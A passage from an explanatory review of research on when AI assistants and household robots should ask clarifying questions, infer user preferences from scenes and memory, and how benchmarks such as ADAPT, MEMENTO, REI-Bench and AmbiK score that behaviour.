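### A teacher who knows the preferences

Fetching one cup requires at most a few yes/no answers. Making breakfast involves many more choices, and nobody can list the useful questions in advance. ADAPT has eight breakfast tasks, such as making toast and coffee, in scenes with 162 movable objects on average. At any moment, the assistant can choose from nearly 60,000 valid actions. It can also ask open questions, such as how the user would like their eggs.

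The user's preferences cover the food, the order of the steps, the equipment and where to serve the meal. Some depend on the kitchen, such as using the espresso machine if there is one and otherwise making pour-over coffee. The score is the fraction of applicable preferences that the assistant satisfied. If it forgets to make the tea, it violates every preference about tea, so the score measures cooking ability as well as understanding of the user.

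Patel and colleagues observe that a language model is bad at uncovering a user's preferences but fairly good at following them once it has them. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of Llama 3.1-70B, a teacher and a student. Only the teacher is given the user's preferences. Training works in four steps.

1. The student prepares breakfast for a simulated user, and the researchers record every step.
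2. At each step, the teacher reads the same history and chooses what it would do. If it makes the same choice as the student, there is nothing to correct.
3. If they differ, the student sees both choices and proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the teacher put almonds on the cereal, for example, the student might propose asking about toppings.
4. A program decides whether the student should learn to ask the question or to copy the teacher's action.

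The last step is needed because the student proposes a question even when it lacks no information. The program calculates how much the question raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action:

$$\Delta_q = P(a^{t} \mid q, x) - P(a^{t} \mid x)$$

Here $a^t$ is the teacher's action, $q$ the question and $x$ the history so far. Suppose the teacher's action is "add almonds", and the student gives it a probability of 5 percent without the question and 45 percent with it. The probability rises by 40 points, so the program adds the question to the training data as the better choice. If the question makes little difference but the student already gave the teacher's action nearly the same probability as its own, the program has the student copy the teacher. If neither holds, the question failed to obtain some missing information, so the program skips that step.

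The formula resembles the value of information, but it leaves out how much the action matters to the user and how disruptive the question is. It measures only how well a question helps the student predict the teacher's action, so avoiding an allergic reaction counts no more than putting a plate on the right table. As written, it also includes the question but not the answer. A question that mentions almonds might raise the probability of adding almonds just by naming them, so the measure could favour leading questions.

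The final training uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, where "preference" means that one output is better than another and has nothing to do with breakfast. The better output $a^+$ is the chosen question or teacher's action, and the worse one $a^-$ is what the student originally did. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid x)}\right)$$

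where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original model, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the original. The model improves by making the better output more likely, and the worse one less likely, than they were before training.

### What the student learned

Patel and colleagues trained the student on 192 breakfasts with 12 simulated users, which gave about 5,000 training examples. They tested it on those users and on four new ones, rotating the users so that each took a turn in the new group. All the methods in the table use Llama 3.1-70B.

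| Method | Preferences satisfied (seen / new users) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% / 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted, free to ask | 34.7% / 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained on its own best attempts | 34.1% / 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions only | 17.5% / 16.5% | 0.9–1.0 |
| Trained on questions and actions, supervised | 35.3% / 34.9% | 2.9 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% / 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
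| Asks before every action | 52.1% / 50.8% | 22 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% / 65.5% | 0 |

A student trained to copy the teacher without adding questions did worse than an assistant that never asks. The teacher puts almonds on the cereal because it knows that this user likes them. A student that can't see the reason may learn to make the same choices, which will be wrong for the next user. Training an assistant on demonstrations by people who know the household well carries the same risk.

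Training on the student's own best attempts, a method called STaR-GATE, did not help either. The untrained model asked so few questions that even its best attempts probably contained few good ones to learn from.

Supervised training on the same chosen questions and actions barely improved on prompting. Patel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the training set is small and there are many possible situations. DPO keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, which seems to have prevented overfitting. As in Ask-to-Act, the supervised model asked far fewer questions than the better-performing one. But DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, without trial and error, so the two experiments don't show that reinforcement learning is the only way to improve on supervised training.

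For seen users, the gap between never asking and knowing the preferences is 38 points. Reflection-DPO closed about 44 percent of it, and asking before every action closed 65 percent. Even the teacher stayed well below 100 percent, often because of mistakes that more questions would not fix, such as toasting the bread and then forgetting the butter.

Reflection-DPO satisfied 9.4 percentage points more of the preferences than the prompted model, but it asked 7.5 more questions per breakfast. With about 5.5 preferences per task, the gain is roughly half a preference per breakfast, or one more satisfied preference for every 15 extra questions. A user with a serious dietary need might accept that, but it is a lot of questions to answer for a minor preference such as a yogurt topping.

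Reflection-DPO learned to ask more questions when more of the user's preferences applied. It still asked four or five more questions than there were preferences to find. Patel and colleagues consider the extra questions reasonable, since another user could have had a preference about the same thing, but they acknowledge that the method asks too many questions because it doesn't penalise them.

The score fell by only about one point for new users, which is encouraging. The student had learned which topics to ask about rather than what the 12 users liked. But the eight tasks were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student would ask good questions about a new task, such as laundry.

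### What is hard to change after training

Training fixes how a policy weighs the benefit of a question against the burden on the user. In Ask-to-Act, each question budget required its own training run on eight graphics processors. A user who becomes less patient, or who wants the robot to keep quiet around a guest, has no setting to adjust. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly criticize fine-tuning methods in general, which typically assume that a question burdens every user equally. Their method, REVOIR, takes this burden as a setting, and it beat Reflection-DPO on ADAPT without any training.

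A builder could soften this by varying the penalty during training and including it in the model's input, so that one model learns to behave differently for patient and impatient users. Neither experiment tried this. The builder would also need to check that the model uses the penalty input, because a model can learn to ignore an input that rarely affects its reward. For example, a penalty between 0.05 and 0.10 points would hardly matter next to the 10 points for success.

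Ask-to-Act also gives 10 points for every delivery, so the robot has no reason to ask more carefully about a medicine bottle than about a cushion. To teach it the difference, a builder would have to include serious mistakes in training and set rewards that reflect how serious they are. An assistant that calculates the value of a question can account for a new loss from a mistake as soon as someone enters it.

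Training also limits what the assistant can ask. None of the three kinds of question in Ask-to-Act can distinguish two identical red cups side by side on a table, although holding one up and asking "This one?" would work. The robot also can't ask an open question about colour, which could replace three yes/no questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues limited the questions so that they could score them reliably and prepare the answers in advance. They expect a language model's rewards to be less accurate when questions and answers are unrestricted, and leave open how accurate the rewards have to be.

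The trained robot struggled even when new tasks only required more questions of a familiar kind. Its success rate fell by nearly 25 points on these tasks, and it succeeded less often the more questions a task required. A builder who expects long clarifications should therefore include them in training, or have the robot switch to a slower calculation when it has asked several questions and still can't tell the cups apart.

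## Choosing the moment to ask, and learning without asking

Even a well-trained robot can ask a good question at a bad moment. If it asks how the user likes their eggs after it has scrambled them, the answer can only help the next time it cooks eggs. It may also ask about something it could have learned by watching the user, or something the user told it last week.

### When an answer comes too late

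*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different stages of a task. Language-model agents attempted 84 software tasks with a detail missing from the instructions and no way to ask about it. A message later supplied the detail, for instance that the user wanted a CSV file. It arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions it typically took with full instructions. For comparison, the agents also attempted each task both with full instructions from the start and without ever learning the detail.

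The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, in percent.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: what to produce | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use: where the data is | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair: what to produce | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
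| Code repair: where the data is | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: rules to follow | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, an agent that was told what to produce after a tenth of the task did almost as well as one that knew from the start. Being told at 30 percent raised success by only 10 points, and by 70 percent it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task, while information about where the data is keeps its value until about halfway.

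The code-repair results don't fit the first conclusion, since learning at the 90 percent mark what to produce still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. The second conclusion is also weak. In the tool-use tasks, the gain from learning where the data is had already fallen from 13 points to 3 by the 30 percent mark, and 3 points is less than one case out of 28. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but most late answers in code repair helped. It is safer to conclude only that early answers tend to help more than late ones, by an amount that depends on the task.

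Late answers also waste work. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated office, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions the agent took before the message arrived that a fully instructed agent would not have taken. Their share rose from zero when the message came at the 10 percent mark to 22 percent when it came at the 90 percent mark. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something, so this is an upper limit on the waste.

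The explanation the researchers offer is that an answer can't improve work the agent has already committed to:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

Here $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the agent's commitment, defined as the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Under this definition, if the first of 20 actions depends on the detail, commitment is already 100 percent after that action, even though 95 percent of the work remains. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole task would avoid this.

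A software agent can usually delete a file and write another, which may be why late answers still helped with code repair. A kitchen robot can't undo frying an egg, but many of its first steps, such as getting out the pan and the eggs, suit any answer. A fixed rule like "ask in the first tenth of the task" would therefore be a poor fit. The robot should ask before the first step that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. If the user may avoid dairy, it should ask before putting butter in the pan. It can wait until the omelette is nearly done to ask where to serve it.

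Language models don't seem to time their questions this way by themselves. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let agents ask questions and warned them in the prompt that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded in only 3 percent of its sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude. BALI's interruption cost falls with the time since the last question but doesn't depend on how far the task has progressed, so it wouldn't correct late asking.

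### Several tasks and one person to ask

Questions also compete with each other for the user's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several software agents that work for one person, each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, send the person a question, or wait. The person is available in each period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question at a time. While its question is unanswered, an agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the information first.

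For an agent that has asked and has no other work left, another search while the person is away makes sense when

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here $q(k)$ is the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures, and $\eta$, $w$ and $c$ are the penalties for having the person answer, for each period of delay and for each search. The person takes $1/a$ periods on average to become available, so the bracket is the penalty that a successful search avoids. With $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, a search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 1/30, or about 3.3 percent. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The chance of success is then 30 percent for the first search, 4.3 percent for the fifth and 2.2 percent for the sixth, so the agent stops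 searching after five failures.

In the model, having other work can lead an agent to ask sooner, even though it can keep busy while it searches. The next table gives the expected total cost when notifying the person costs 1, the other costs are as before, and a single search has a 50 percent chance of answering the question.

| | No other work | One period of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, ask if that fails | 3.10 | 3.60 |
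| Ask at once, search if the person is away | 3.30 | 3.55 |

An agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, but not while it searches, so when it has other work to do, it does better to ask at once, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. The saving is small, 0.05 out of 3.60, but the example shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

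When several agents have questions for one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the others. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the information itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably have to ask. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can settle, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the person free for C. No priority score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders.

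Exact planning becomes impractical as tasks multiply, so Wang and colleagues add up the cost of each task alone and a charge for each pair that shares the person:

$$\hat V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} \bigl(V_{ij} - V_i - V_j\bigr)$$

$V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ with the person's full attention, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share that attention. If both tasks can only wait for the person, the charge is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by $a$. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time ($a = 0.5$), the charge is 2, because the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

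On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost 0.07 percent more than the optimum on average. It cost 18 percent less than always asking and 29 percent less than searching once and then asking. A version without the pair charges came within about 1 percent of the full policy, so most of the saving in these small sets came from handling each task well on its own. The charges helped more in larger sets, reducing the cost by 12 percent with 48 tasks.

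Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out four purchasing tasks at a time, with a scripted person answering their questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the pair charges saved 11 percent on average. That figure is very uncertain because there were only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27 percent, though the model itself predicts a saving of 9 percent.

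The advice to ask early and keep working suits a robot with several chores to do. It can chop vegetables while the user thinks about the sauce, but it would have to stop chopping to look for a recipe card. A robot in the same room can also often see whether the user is free, which the software agents have to estimate. Being able to withdraw a question is less useful to a robot. It can withdraw a message from the user's phone, but a question asked aloud has already interrupted the user. The model also leaves out an easy option that a robot often has, which is to act on a guess and let the user correct it.

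### Following the speaker

People often clarify a vague request by what they do next. In *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024), a person in a simulated home asks a robot for a cup, says "I will be in the bathroom", and starts walking. The house may have two bathrooms, so the robot can't tell from the words alone where to take the cup. It could ask which one, but it only needs to watch briefly to see where the person is going.

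The benchmark has 480 tasks in ten houses. Before each task the robot explores the house to learn the layout. In some tasks the person walks off, as above. In others the person has already moved the object and gives a hint about where it is, and in a third group nothing relevant has changed.

Min and colleagues tested two systems, Reasoner and Prompter. Reasoner runs on GPT-4o. Every 20 time steps, the program describes the rooms the person could be heading for, and the model judges whether it has enough evidence of the destination. If not, the robot follows the person; otherwise, it goes to fetch the cup. Prompter runs on GPT-3.5 and decides only once, at the start, whether to follow.

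While the robot is following the user, it isn't fetching the cup. This is the same trade-off as between asking and being corrected. If following would reveal what the user wants, it is worthwhile when it takes fewer steps than a guess would waste on average. If two bathrooms are equally likely and 60 steps apart, a guess wastes 30 steps on average, so following for 20 is worthwhile. If the robot is 90 percent sure, a guess wastes only 6 steps on average, and the robot should act on its guess instead.

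The systems were poor at telling these cases apart. With perfect perception, Reasoner succeeded in 75 percent of tasks where the person's destination was ambiguous, but only 15 percent where it was clear. Prompter succeeded in 65 and 4 percent, respectively. Both kept following people even when their words left only one plausible destination. The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a clear task counts as a failure if the robot follows for more than 50 steps, even if it then delivers the cup. In ambiguous tasks, Reasoner often made the opposite mistake and stopped following too soon.

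With the robot's own perception, Reasoner's success fell to 33 percent on ambiguous tasks and 3 percent on clear ones. These models are old, and current ones may judge the evidence better. The comparison is still useful for testing robots, because a test with only ambiguous requests would have made constant following look like good judgement.

### Letting the scene fill in the request

A robot can also use the state of the home to infer what the user leaves unsaid. In an example from *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a grandmother says that rain is coming into her office and that her grandson is about to call, and asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready. The office window is open, and both the cup and the table are dirty. A robot that notices this doesn't need to ask whether to close the window or wash the cup.

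TaskGround works in three stages. A language model first picks out the relevant objects from a list of everything in the home, and a program adds their rooms and the relations between them. The model then turns the request into an ordered list of conditions, such as a closed window and a clean cup on a clean table. Fixed household rules add conditions the model may have missed, such as closing the dishwasher before starting it. Finally, a program converts the conditions into actions.

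Li and colleagues tested TaskGround on 400 tasks in two simulators. In VirtualHome, GPT-5 reached the right final state in 45.5 percent of tasks when it planned directly from the full description of the home, and in 73.5 percent with TaskGround. When the order of the steps also mattered, success rose from 26 to 46 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, went from 0 to 47.5 percent on tasks where only the final state mattered. A family could run a model of that size at home, without sending a description of every room to an outside company.

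Cutting down the description of the home wasn't enough by itself. For the first kind of task, GPT-5 kept 96 percent of the relevant objects on average, but only about a third of the objects it kept were relevant. When it then planned actions directly, it met 82 percent of the hidden conditions, compared with 91 percent when it listed the conditions first.

The robot started with a complete and accurate description of the home, which no real robot has. The experiment shows that a robot can use the scene to interpret many vague requests. It doesn't show how many questions this would avoid, because the robot couldn't ask any.

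### Remembering earlier answers

A household robot that asks which cup is the user's favourite can remember the answer and avoid asking again. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, tested whether language models can use such memories. In the first stage of their benchmark, MEMENTO, a simulated robot receives full instructions that also mention something personal, such as which cup is the user's favourite. In the second stage, it gets the same task with only the personal reference, such as "my favourite cup", and a cup of another colour stands next to the right one. Because the home and the correct result are the same in both stages, any drop in success should come mainly from failing to use the memory.

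Some second-stage tasks require one memory and others require two. The program gives the model five stored episodes, always including the necessary ones. The table shows success rates in percent. The numbers in brackets are the share of each goal that the robot completed, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Full instructions | One memory | Two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 (88.0) | 63.9 (86.7) |
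| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 (69.3) | 33.3 (64.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 91.0 | 67.2 (72.6) | 36.1 (68.9) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0 | 66.7 (72.2) | 8.3 (51.3) |

GPT-4o could therefore manage without asking in most of the tasks that relied on one memory. Kwon and colleagues attribute the further drop with two memories to a failure to coordinate them. That looks right for Llama-3.1-70B, but a simpler explanation may fit GPT-4o's figures in brackets. It completed almost the same share of the goal with two memories as with one, and a longer task gives it more chances to get one part wrong. If it got each of two parts right 85.1 percent of the time, independently, it would get both right 72 percent of the time. That isn't far above the 63.9 percent it scored, especially since there were probably only 36 such tasks, judging by the scores.

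The type of memory mattered more. The models usually recalled what a user meant by a particular object, such as a favourite cup, but did much worse with routines that involve several objects and places, such as "my remote work setup". They tended to fall back on common sense. When one user asked for the playtime arrangement, the model put the toys on a table in the TV room, although they were on a bench in the stored episode.

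Giving the models more episodes made this worse, even though the right one was always among them. But retrieving too few episodes can miss the right one. When Kwon and colleagues let the search run without help, the top three episodes included the right one 86.1 percent of the time, and the top five 96.5 percent. To address this, they kept a separate profile of each user, which records objects, places and the order of routines as a network of linked facts. The profile improved results for every model, with the largest gains on routines.

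Shortening the stored episodes to summaries left GPT-4o's success rate at 83.3 percent but lowered that of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 63.3 to 43.3 percent. The full episodes had also shown Llama how to carry out a task. A builder who uses a small model may therefore want to keep both the profile and some full episodes.

### When a remembered preference no longer applies

MEMENTO's users never change their minds, which makes relying on memory look safer than it is. FAMER's memory of past episodes has the same weakness if it stores a preference as a permanent fact. If a user's taste in snacks has a 5 percent chance of changing each week, the probability that the remembered snack is still right falls to 81 percent after four weeks and 77 percent after five. Under the snack scoring, with a question penalty of 0.05 points, checking is worthwhile once that probability drops below 80 percent, so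 the robot should ask again in the fifth week. If the user happily eats the snack before then, the robot can restart the count.

*CarryOn* (2026) tests revised preferences on a real robot that makes sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The robot followed the new preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. Because the score counts subtasks, the four errors could have spoiled one sandwich or several. Another test swaps the ingredients after the robot has stored their locations, and the robot can correct its memory with new observations. Observing the ingredients can't reveal that a preference has changed, so the robot has to learn that from what the user says or does.

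A preference may also apply only in some situations. A user may want breakfast made without questions on a workday but want to discuss the menu when friends are coming. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) therefore treats preferences about how an assistant should interact as dependent on the user, the context, the aspect of behaviour and the time. Its tests of four memory systems with four language models, all on personal software assistants, found two kinds of failure. Systems that retrieve stored passages rarely supplied the relevant preference when the assistant had to decide. Keeping the preferences in a file helped the assistant choose the right setting, but it then applied them in the wrong contexts.

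For a robot, the second failure is harder to notice. If the memory is missing, the robot repeats an earlier question and the user complains, whereas a robot that applies the workday rule on a Sunday makes the wrong breakfast without asking. It is safer to store the circumstances with each answer and to treat the memory as a hint when the current circumstances differ.

### Noticing when someone needs help

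Sometimes the user hasn't asked for anything, and the robot has to decide whether to step in. Asking "Do you need help?" every few minutes would be tiresome. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns the scenarios of the MindPower benchmark into live simulations in which the robot watches events and can act or do nothing at each step.

In one scenario, David doesn't know that someone has moved the apple to the refrigerator. The robot shouldn't correct him straight away, because he may not want the apple. It should wait until he looks for it and can't find it, then bring it to him. So the robot has to know what David believes and whether his mistake is keeping him from something he wants.

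The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After every observation, a component called the trigger chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person, generate an action or do nothing. It applies high-confidence rules to the easy cases and uses a language model for the rest. Another model extracted the rules from earlier successes and failures.

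| | Stepped in at the right time | Stayed silent when no one needed help | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When someone needed help, MindClaw missed the right moment to intervene nearly two-thirds of the time and completed the task about one time in seven. The paper's abstract gives 36.63 percent for timely interventions, but the results table gives 35.71 percent, which matches the paper's reported average.

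A high score for silence means little by itself. OneThinker never acted, so it got a perfect score for silence and averaged 50 percent across the two timing measures. MindClaw's average of 67.8 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds. False alarms still matter a great deal in a real home, where nobody needs help for most of the day. If a robot watched 200 episodes a day in which nobody needed help, then at their measured error rates GPT-5.4 would intervene needlessly about once a day and MindClaw about once every five days.

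Without the table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks, and its trigger missed 76 percent of the cases that required action. Without the rules from earlier attempts, it completed 3.1 percent of tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't let the robot ask questions, though asking might help with the missed cases. If David has opened two cupboards and the robot is only half sure what he wants, asking "Are you looking for the apple?" would be less intrusive than the wrong action and more useful than silence.

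### One request from start to finish

These methods can work together on a single request. Suppose that one afternoon the user walks past and says, "Could you get me something to drink?" As in the snack task, the right drink earns 0.5 points, a wrong one loses 0.25, and each question loses 0.05. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. **Look.** The kitchen has tea and coffee but no juice, which leaves two drinks.
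2. **Recall.** On past afternoons, the user chose tea seven times out of ten and coffee the other three. If the robot made tea now, its expected score would be 0.275. Asking would guarantee the right drink, so the answer is worth 0.225 points, and memory alone doesn't justify skipping the question.
3. **Wait.** Both drinks need hot water, so the robot fills the kettle and watches where the user goes. When they want coffee, they go to the study 95 percent of the time, and when they want tea, only 30 percent. Otherwise they sit on the sofa. If they sat on the sofa, which has about an even chance, tea would rise to 97 percent and the answer would be worth only 0.02 points. The robot would then make tea without asking. This time they go to the study, and coffee rises to 58 percent.
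4. **Ask.** The answer is now worth 0.32 points. The robot asks "Tea or coffee?" while the water heats, because nothing it has done so far depends on the answer.

If the user says coffee, the robot should remember that they wanted coffee while working in the study. If it records only that they now prefer coffee, it may bring the wrong drink the next time they sit down on the sofa.

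## Testing whether the assistant understood and asked well

An assistant's success rate isn't enough to judge it by, because a success doesn't show whether the assistant understood the request or asked well. If a robot brings coffee and the user drinks it, the delivery was right, but the robot may have made a lucky guess or asked something it didn't need to know.

### Five things to measure separately

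- How often did the assistant infer the right wish?
- When it had the right wish, how often did its actions fulfil it?
- How many questions did it ask?
- How many did it need to ask?
- What did the questions cost the user?

To test whether the assistant understood the user, the evaluator needs a record of the goal the assistant inferred before it acted. Asking a language model for its goal afterwards is unreliable, because it can make up one that fits what it did. A question to the user was needed if its possible answers would have led to different actions and the assistant couldn't have found the answer by looking around or remembering.

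Suppose two assistants each handle 100 requests, and in 40 of them the user has left out something the assistant could learn by asking one question. These numbers are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 80 | 80 |
| Right wish inferred | 96 | 88 |
| Completed when the wish was right | 83% | 91% |
| Questions asked | 90 | 30 |
| Needed questions asked (out of 40) | 40 | 25 |
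| Needless questions | 50 | 5 |
| User's time per question | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |
| User's time in total | 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Both assistants failed 20 times, but for different reasons. A misunderstood 4 requests and failed to carry out 16 it had understood, so its builder should work on planning and handling. B misunderstood 12 and failed to carry out the other 8, and it skipped 15 questions it should have asked. A reader could not tell which problem an assistant has from a combined figure, such as Ask-to-Act's efficiency score.

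B asked a third as many questions as A, but B's were open questions that took longer to answer, so A took up less of the user's time. The ranking reverses if the user also needs more than 1.5 seconds after each question to get back to what they were doing.

### When tokens and questions disagree

The same kind of reversal occurs in real results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report how many questions and tokens each method used on their question-answering task. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B when the assistant's answer is final.

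| Method | Correctness | Questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 2,600 |
| REVOIR, tightest message limits | 0.537 | 1.9 | 10,600 |
| ReAct, choosing among 20 samples | 0.564 | 5.6 | 73,900 |

REVOIR asked the user fewer questions but used four times as many tokens as ReAct, mostly to simulate answers that the user never saw. Token counts are a reasonable measure of computing costs, but they don't show how much the assistant burdens the user.

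Either method can come out ahead on time, depending on whether an evaluator counts the seconds of attention the user gives or the length of the whole exchange. REVOIR generated about 3,500 output tokens, and ReAct about 300. Suppose the model produces 100 tokens a second, one after another, and the user takes ten seconds to answer each question. REVOIR then takes up 19 seconds of the user's attention and ReAct 38, but the whole exchange lasts 54 seconds with REVOIR and 41 with ReAct. Running REVOIR's simulations in parallel would shorten the wait. An evaluator should report attention and waiting time separately, since a user who can do something else while waiting may not mind the delay.

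### Scoring the decision to ask

*SG-CoT* (2026), a study of robot planning, scores the detection of ambiguity separately from success. The robot earns the detection point for an ambiguous instruction by asking for clarification, but for a clear one it earns the point only by carrying out the correct actions. A robot that recognises a clear instruction but plans badly therefore loses the detection point, which makes the score harder to interpret.

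A robot earns the detection point on an ambiguous instruction by asking any question, even a useless one. Useless questions should lower the success rate because they leave the ambiguity unresolved, but a robot that asks one and then guesses between two cups will still succeed half the time.

*ProGAL-VLA* (2026) describes a test in which the robot has to carry out clear instructions correctly and hold back on ambiguous ones. One scene contains two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. "Pick up the blue block" is clear, while "get the red one" could mean any of three objects. To pass on the ambiguous instruction, the robot only has to signal that it needs clarification, not compose a question. A robot could therefore pass this test and then ask "What colour?", which wouldn't help because all three objects are red. An evaluator can check whether a question helps by counting how many candidates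 remain after each answer.

Derner cites research in which rewording a request without changing its meaning shifted the rate at which an agent acted by tens of percentage points. A test that uses one phrasing per request may therefore measure the assistant's reaction to that phrasing.

### REI-Bench: finding out what "it" means

*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tests whether a robot planner can work out what a vague expression refers to. In one example, the user has talked about making a baked potato and then says, "Now, put a heated one in the sink." The planner has to infer from the earlier conversation that "one" means a potato. The intended response is always to act, so the benchmark doesn't test asking.

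The benchmark has 2,700 examples in simulated homes, at nine levels of vagueness. Each level combines one of three ways of naming objects with one of three kinds of conversation. The user may name objects throughout, name them only in the earlier conversation, or name each one once and then use phrases like "it" or "the heated one". The conversation may be complete, contain a misleading name such as "Mrs. Rose" when there is a rose in the room, or contain a misleading name and also lack some useful mentions.

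Jiang and colleagues divide failures into those where the planner missed the right object and those where it found the object but didn't complete the task. The table gives percentages for the complete conversations. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the failure rate among cases where the planner found the right object.

| Model | Objects named | Succeeded | Missed the object | Found it but failed | Failure rate once found |
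|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Throughout | 45.0 | 7.1 | 47.9 | 52 |
| | In conversation only | 25.9 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 59 |
| | Once | 24.3 | 46.2 | 29.5 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Throughout | 46.9 | 22.6 | 30.5 | 39 |
| | In conversation only | 30.1 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 51 |
| | Once | 22.1 | 53.9 | 24.0 | 52 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Throughout | 27.0 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 62 |
| | In conversation only | 19.8 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 67 |
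| | Once | 14.7 | 57.8 | 27.5 | 65 |

When the user named every object, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B had nearly the same success rate, but GPT-4o-mini found the right object in 93 percent of cases and Llama in only 77 percent. These two real models show the same pattern as the hypothetical assistants A and B.

Jiang and colleagues note that execution errors became rarer as the instructions became vaguer, but these errors fell as a share of all cases only because fewer cases reached execution. Once the planner had found the object, it failed slightly more often with vague instructions. An evaluator who looked only at the raw share might conclude that vagueness improved execution.

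The headline drop in success of up to 36.9 points has several causes. Llama's success rate fell from 57.7 percent on a plain instruction without any conversation to 20.8 percent on the hardest level. Adding a complete conversation in which the user names every object already lowered success by 10.8 points. With the shortened conversations, the vague expressions lowered success by about 29.5 points, from 50.3 to 20.8 percent.

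The choice of tasks probably favours Llama too. Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that Llama 3.1-8B had completed from the original instructions, and GPT-4o-mini then rewrote those instructions in a more conversational style. Llama completed only 57.7 percent of the rewritten versions, which suggests that conversational phrasing alone can cause many failures, even when the user names every object.

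Having the model restate the instruction plainly before planning raised Llama's success by about 6.5 points on average. With complete conversations, the gain was 12 points when the user had named everything and only 3.5 to 7 points when the instruction was vague. Removing the conversation raised success almost as much on the fully named instructions, so much of the benefit there probably came from giving the planner less text to read.

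Jiang and colleagues chose these small models because many robots run such models on board. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a large current model would perform, but the division of failures is still worth copying.

### AmbiK: when a good assistant should ask

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, with one clear and one ambiguous version in each pair. In one example, a robot in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or, in the ambiguous version, "a mug". Language models helped write the pairs, and people checked them. Everything is text, so a robot's ability to see and grip objects doesn't affect the results.

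The ambiguous instructions fall into three types, according to how the robot should respond.

- In 42 percent, the gap concerns the user's preferences, as with the mug. The robot should always ask.
- In 42.5 percent, common sense fills the gap, such as using the toaster to toast bread. The robot should seldom ask.
- In 15.5 percent, the gap concerns safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should usually work this out, but an obvious question is more acceptable because a mistake is more dangerous.

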